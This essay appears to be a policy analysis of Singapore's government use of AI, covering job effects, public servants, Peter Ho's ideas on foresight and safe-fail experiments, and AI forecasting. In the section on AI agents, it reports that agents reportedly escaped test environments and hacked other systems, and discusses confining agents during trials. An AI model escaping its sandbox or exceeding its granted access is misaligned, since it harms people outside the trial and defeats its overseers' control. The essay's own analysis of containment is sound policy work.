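The most encouraging evidence comes from the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance*, published in August 2026. Its author, the economist Sarah Liu, used online job advertisements to identify firms that were using AI, then linked this to administrative records. A year after firms adopted AI, their revenue was up 16% and their employment 8%, according to the news report *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026).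 New hiring more than made up for any job losses.

The method may make AI look better for jobs than it is. A firm that advertises for people with AI skills is by definition hiring, while one that buys a chatbot and leaves posts empty may not be counted as an AI user. Firms that adopt AI may also grow by taking business from firms that do not, so jobs could rise at the adopters without rising across the economy. Liu found no link yet between AI adoption and higher productivity or profit, whereas Tan had told Parliament in May that seven in ten firms using AI were already seeing productivity gains. Firms may have reported gains that were too small or too recent to appear in their accounts.

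AI had not caused mass job losses in Singapore by mid-2026, but most firms had barely started using it. This is consistent with the early part of Amara's law, but also with the large effects never coming.

Wong hopes to spread the change over about a decade so that workers have time to retrain. In May, Minister of State Jasmin Lau (2026) had said in *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion* that Singapore could not slow AI's development. The two positions are compatible because a government has some influence over how local firms use AI, even if it cannot stop others from building it. But those firms compete with foreign ones that may move faster, so Singapore cannot count on having ten years.

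### Public servants

The government is also an employer, and it was slow to address the downside for its own staff. In November 2025 the MP Poh Li San asked how it would help public servants whose jobs might become redundant because of AI agents, which can act on their own, such as by sending emails or updating records. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's written answer, *MDDI's response to PQ on Deployment of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), promised a "careful approach" to the technology and training for officers to do more demanding work, but did not say what would happen to anyone whose job disappeared.

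Chan Chun Sing, the minister in charge of the public service, answered nine months later in *Workforce Transitions in the Public Service* (Chan, 2026). He said agencies will first try to retrain affected officers and move them to other posts, in the same agency or elsewhere. Where that is not possible, they will offer financial support and help in finding work. He expected most changes to be gradual, partly because agencies can leave posts empty when people go. The policy is reasonable, but he did not estimate how many officers it might affect. The question is practical because almost 70% of public officers regularly use AI tools, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's response to PQ on measuring productivity gains*.

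### AI as a planning tool

In his lecture to the Conference on Complex Systems on 30 September 2019, Ho presented AI as a tool for running a city. Combined with more computing power, it would let agencies compare many kinds of data, including images and voice recordings, and find patterns in how people behave. They could then time new infrastructure to match population and economic growth, improve public services, and plan land use and transport further ahead. More than 80% of Singapore's people live in its 23 public housing towns. Before building another, planners could study who was likely to live there and what they would want nearby.

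Ho wanted Singapore's planning to rely less on guesswork. He said it had been "much more art than science" and recalled a rule of thumb that demand for energy and water grew twice as fast as the population, though he did not know whether the rule had any basis. The Centre for Liveable Cities, a government think tank, was working with the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complexity, to find better rules of thumb. One of their tools was agent-based modelling, in which researchers give many simulated residents rules of behaviour, let them interact and observe the effects on the whole city.

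To support his case, Ho cited a wrong growth rate for the world's data. He said that it would grow from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and called this 61% a year, but it is about 27%. At 61%, the total would have reached roughly 925 zettabytes. He also said that the previous two years had produced 90% of all the data in history, but at a steady 27% a year they would have produced about 38%. These errors don't affect his argument much, since 27% a year is still fast.

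A more serious difficulty is that AI of this kind learns from the past. It can help decide how many clinics a new town needs if the residents resemble those of the last one, but it is much less help with an unprecedented shock. Ho had criticised scenario planning for much the same weakness. Patterns in data also do not show which thing caused the other, a problem he had raised earlier in the same lecture. If older people live near clinics, they may have moved there for the clinics, or the government may have built the clinics for them.

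Ho did not discuss the risks of the planning tools, although he had told GovInsider that same year that people should look for technology's downsides. Officials would need a lot of information about residents to learn their "needs and social aspirations". When the police gained access to TraceTogether data, Singaporeans found out that the state may not keep a promise about how it will use such information.

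## Imagination and small experiments in an age of AI, 2020 to 2026

Public remarks by Ho about AI from 2020 to 2024 are hard to find. When the National University of Singapore gave him an honorary degree in July 2024, he urged the university to show boldness and "a willingness to take some risk". In NUS's account of the ceremony, *Commencement 2024* (2024), the Chief Justice, who also received a degree, brought up AI, but Ho did not. No remarks by Ho on AI from 2026 have been found either, though he may have made some.

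Ho's main statement from these years is the keynote that opened a symposium at Singapore's ArtScience Museum on 15 November 2025. In that keynote, *Navigating Complexity Through Imagination*, Ho (2025) argued that governments need imagination because analysing the past cannot prepare them for something new. The other speakers included architects, artists and the science-fiction writer Ken Liu, according to ArtScience Museum's *Generous Futures, Woven Together* (2025), which helps to explain his choice of subject. In the text that the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) published, he mentioned AI only once, at the end, where he suggested that imagination "may prove our most valuable contribution to governance". The rest is general advice about government, which readers would have to apply to AI themselves.

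### Learning from the past

Ho's main example of relying too much on the recent past was the Fukushima nuclear plant. By his account, a 2007 review of its safety guidelines used data from a 1938 earthquake and dismissed a much larger one in 869 as "too historical", despite archaeological evidence. In 2011 an earthquake much like the one in 869 sent a tsunami over the plant's defences. Ho blamed the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the examples that come most easily to mind.

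Ho argued that complex systems can shift suddenly to new patterns that make precedents irrelevant. Fukushima supports a slightly different conclusion, because there was a relevant precedent and the reviewers left it out. They needed a longer record more than imagination. One such earthquake in about 1,100 years suggests, very roughly, a chance of one in a thousand each year, or 4% over a nuclear plant's 40-year life, which is far too high to ignore.

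Ho also drew on the psychologist Gary Klein's research on firefighters, who have no time to compare options and so act on the first pattern from experience that resembles the fire they face. Ho wants government leaders to build a similar stock of patterns through training, simulations and real crises.

But patterns come from the past too, so they help least with the unprecedented events that worry Ho most. Firefighters also attend many fires and soon learn whether a decision worked, whereas a minister may face one pandemic in a career and not know for years whether closing the schools was right. Ho left out a further step in Klein's account that suits his argument better. Before acting, a commander pictures how the plan would unfold in that particular building and changes it if something would go wrong. Officials can practise this with an exercise Klein calls a premortem. For example, a team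 planning to let an AI system handle benefit claims could imagine that the project had failed badly a year later, write down why, and then fix the plan.

### Mavericks and separate units

Ho thinks most governments discourage this kind of thinking. Bureaucracies value predictability and rules, which he accepts bring stability and accountability. But a new idea has to pass through several layers of review, each inclined to avoid risk and keep to existing policy. If five layers each approved 80% of unusual ideas, only about a third would reach the top.

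One of his remedies is to put up with mavericks, people who challenge conventional wisdom. He said successful leaders of change tolerate them "even if they do not embrace them", which is close to how CSF staff describe their own position in government. Many mavericks are wrong, though people mostly remember the ones who were right. A cheap trial is often the best way for a leader to tell which are right.

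Another remedy is to set up a separate unit, an idea of Clayton Christensen's that Ho had already recommended in 2017. In the keynote he said that such a unit should work outside standard procedures but keep its access to money. Ho gave DARPA too much credit when he said it produced the internet, GPS and quantum computing. DARPA funded the internet's forerunner, but the US Air Force led the development of GPS, and quantum computing grew out of physics research in many countries. His Singaporean example, the Future Systems Directorate, tested ideas that led to what the armed forces call their third generation. Ho once ran the ministry it belonged to, so his praise is not neutral.

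Autonomy also has a particular drawback when the experiment involves AI. Standard procedures slow an idea down, but they bring in lawyers, auditors and security staff who may notice that a trial could do harm outside the unit. A unit exempt from those procedures needs its own people to check for such harm.

### Reserves of imagination

Ho's broadest proposal was that nations should build "reserves of imagination", much as Singapore keeps financial reserves and draws its water from local catchment, imports, recycling and desalination. Spare capacity helps when something fails, though it looks wasteful before then. The reserves he has in mind are mostly people, such as officials who have taken part in national scenario exercises, former CSF staff now working across the ministries, and outsiders on advisory boards. The CSF also consults science-fiction writers because they can turn a complicated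 future into a story that people can follow. He thinks this costs little money and that the greater difficulty is the discomfort new ideas cause.

Nobody can count a government's independent thinkers the way a finance ministry counts its reserves, so a government may discover only in a crisis that it has fewer than it thought. Ho's methods could reduce the number. He praised the national scenarios for spreading a common vocabulary and "thinking patterns" among civil servants, but he also wanted people who think differently, so that a single mistake does not mislead everyone. Training every official in the same method works against that. CSF staff seem aware of the danger. In the foreword to their February 2026 handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, they invite readers to disagree with it.

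### Safe-fail experiments and AI agents

Ho still recommends the safe-fail experiments he proposed in 2008. They let officials test an idea without committing the whole government to it, and expand the experiment if it works. One of his examples is the financial regulator's sandbox.

He contrasted this with "fail-safe", which he took to mean that "you risk nothing but also achieve nothing". Engineers instead use "fail-safe" for a device that goes into a safe state when it breaks, as a train's air brakes come on when the pressure drops. A good safe-fail experiment usually needs parts that are fail-safe in this sense.

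The approach works only if the limits hold. The following illustration is not Ho's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a trial costs 5 and has a 30% chance of a gain worth 100. Whether or not it succeeds, it also has a chance *p* of escaping its bounds and causing a loss of 10,000. Its expected value is:

0.30 × 100 − 5 − 10,000*p* = 25 − 10,000*p*

The trial is worth running only if *p* is below 0.25%, or one in 400. If each trial that produced no gain yielded lessons worth 10, the threshold would rise only to 0.32%. Reducing the possible loss has a much larger effect. If an escape would cause a loss of only 50, the trial would be worth running at any chance of escape below 50%.

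Officials would also find it hard to show that the risk was low enough. They would need about 1,200 trials without an escape to be 95% confident that the chance per trial was below 0.25%, by the rule of thumb that applies to driverless cars. A 0.2% chance would meet that limit, but a government that ran 100 such trials would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. A positive average outcome would not be reassuring if the country could not recover from the loss.

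AI agents bring this problem into ordinary office work, because an agent with access to email, records or payments can affect people outside the trial within seconds. In July 2026, six months after Singapore issued its governance framework for agents, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood". She expected it to take "quite a long time" to appreciate the range of problems (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). An official who does not know what could go wrong cannot sensibly estimate the chance of an escape or the loss it would cause. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

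Governments can still run trials, but they should start by limiting the possible loss, since they cannot yet estimate how likely a loss is. An agency can give an AI agent copies of records instead of the originals, prevent it from making payments or sending anything, cut it off from outside networks and have an officer approve each action. The agency can then relax one limit at a time. However, officials learn less about how an agent would behave with real authority when it is tightly confined.

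The Central Provident Fund Board, which manages Singaporeans' compulsory savings, already uses AI to transcribe and summarise calls. This saves 20,000 hours a year, according to *Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing at Public Service Festival* (Chan, 2026). This use is near the safe end because a bad summary may inconvenience a caller, but staff can usually correct it. Chan also asked every agency to start by transforming one process that consumes an inordinate amount of time, money or staff. Starting with one process fits Ho's advice, but choosing such a big one may not, because its failure would probably affect many people.

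The risks of small trials also add up. Public officers have built several thousand AI bots on a government platform, as Teo said in MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit*. Most are presumably harmless, but if 3,000 bots each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm, about three would cause it. Somebody therefore has to watch the total risk, because no team running its own small experiment will see it.

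### Has foresight helped?

In the keynote, Ho said that Singapore's "cognitive reserves" had proved their value in SARS, the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19. The first two are doubtful examples. Both began before the CSF existed. Singapore already had national scenarios, but SARS still caught it by surprise. Elsewhere in the keynote, Ho cited the 2008 crisis as one that few had anticipated, and he did not say what foresight had contributed to the response.

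Ho was more specific about Covid-19. The government quickly treated it as a national crisis, which he credited to the experience of SARS, years of scenario planning and cooperation between agencies. These causes are hard to separate, and the most obvious, the experience of SARS, drew on memory more than imagination. Ho also admitted that the pandemic had exceeded planning assumptions about lockdowns, social isolation and the management of information.

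Liana Tang, the CSF's former deputy director, described a similar mixture in *What Does Foresight Work Look Like in a Pandemic?* (2022). According to Tang, the plans and facilities left from SARS helped at first. But people without symptoms often spread the new virus, so masks mattered more than planners had expected, and Singapore struggled to maintain its stock. The CSF normally looked 10 to 15 years ahead, but now had to focus on the next year at most. It sent officials fortnightly briefs on subjects such as cybersecurity and newly vulnerable groups, and some of its staff helped with the emergency. Sport Singapore, the national sports agency, used the briefs to write scenarios for its next two years. The team was evidently useful during the crisis, but this doesn't show that it had prepared the government for it.

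The closest thing to an outside assessment is *Limits to Strategic Foresight*, an RSIS commentary by Shashi Jayakumar and Adrian Kuah from May 2020. They doubted that any system could have foreseen Covid-19 in detail, and they credited agencies with years of preparation for epidemics and food shortages. But they noted a lapse in judging the risk to foreign workers' dormitories, the crowded housing where most of Singapore's infections that year occurred. They also warned that centralising foresight within the government "creates a single point of failure", and preferred a looser network in which universities, charities and friendly critics would interpret weak signals for themselves. In their view, officials should look harder at a signal when two groups read it differently, instead of pressing the groups to agree.

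Five years later Ho drew on James Surowiecki's "wisdom of crowds", as Jayakumar and Kuah had, to praise the government's existing practice of consulting outsiders. Jayakumar and Kuah's criticism is still the stronger argument. Crowds judge well when their members think independently, and people the government invites to discuss its questions are less independent than people who choose their own questions. Even these critics have links to Ho. He sits on RSIS's board of governors, according to PRECISE's *Mr Peter Ho*, and he was a trustee of Kuah's university until 2023.

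No independent study appears to have measured whether the CSF has improved government decisions, partly because a prevented crisis leaves little evidence. The CSF compiled lists of emerging issues in 2009 and 2013. An outsider with access to these lists could do a partial test by checking which issues later became important, which crises they missed, and whether any agency acted differently because of them.

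The government's scenarios about AI allow a small test of this kind. By the time Tang wrote ETHOS's *AI, Technology & Singapore* (2025), she had moved to the government's Smart Nation strategy office. In one of her three scenarios, AI has displaced many knowledge workers by 2025, people call for unemployment insurance, and trust in the government falls to a record low. As a forecast this was wrong, since AI had not caused mass job losses even by mid-2026. But the scenario led Tang to ask whether Singapore's safety nets could cope with long unemployment among white-collar workers, well over a year before Parliament debated a similar question in May 2026. The value of raising it early depends on whether the ministries used that time.

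### Imagination, forecasting and AI

Ho gave no argument for his closing suggestion about imagination and AI. Four days later, the World Economic Forum published *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a paper written with the OECD that lends the suggestion some support. It drew on the views of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, who valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive work. Many distrusted its output because it sometimes invents facts, and thought it relied too heavily on existing knowledge to be forward-looking. Tang had similar trouble with earlier software in 2020, when the volume of pandemic news overwhelmed the CSF's digital tools and the team relied on its librarian.

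These opinions are weak evidence about what AI can do in late 2026, because they are about older tools and come from people whose own work AI might replace. AI's forecasting has improved very quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

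This does not refute Ho, because forecasting and imagination are different tasks. In a forecasting contest, the organisers write the questions, such as whether a country will close its borders by a certain date, so somebody has already imagined the event before the forecasters estimate its probability. Ho quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to them. A bot might estimate the odds of a border closure accurately when asked but never raise the possibility itself. The result also does not show that AI lacks imagination, since a contest of this kind does not test for it. Foresight may also involve choosing a future to work towards. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) includes the ethical and accountable design of the future in its definition of responsible foresight, and forecasting scores do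 not measure that.

A fairer test would be to ask officials and AI models separately for the 20 developments most likely to catch Singapore off guard in the next ten years. Judges could rate each list's originality and plausibility without knowing who or what had produced it, and later events would show which list had included more of the surprises that occurred. The limit of 20 matters because a model can easily generate thousands of possibilities, and a list that long would include nearly everything and so be useless.

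Schelling's point also applies to AI models, but their blind spots probably differ from those of officials. Ho's argument for diversity therefore implies that a government should draw on both officials and models. It would lose much of the benefit if every agency consulted the same model, because that model would be another single point of failure.

If AI did better on such a test, people would still have to choose among the possibilities and answer for the choice. Chan told public servants that AI cannot be the solution when they are not clear what the problem is. Josephine Teo has said that people who use AI cannot simply blame it for bad results. Responsibility may remain a human contribution longer than imagination does, because a government must answer to its citizens for a decision even when the idea came from a machine.
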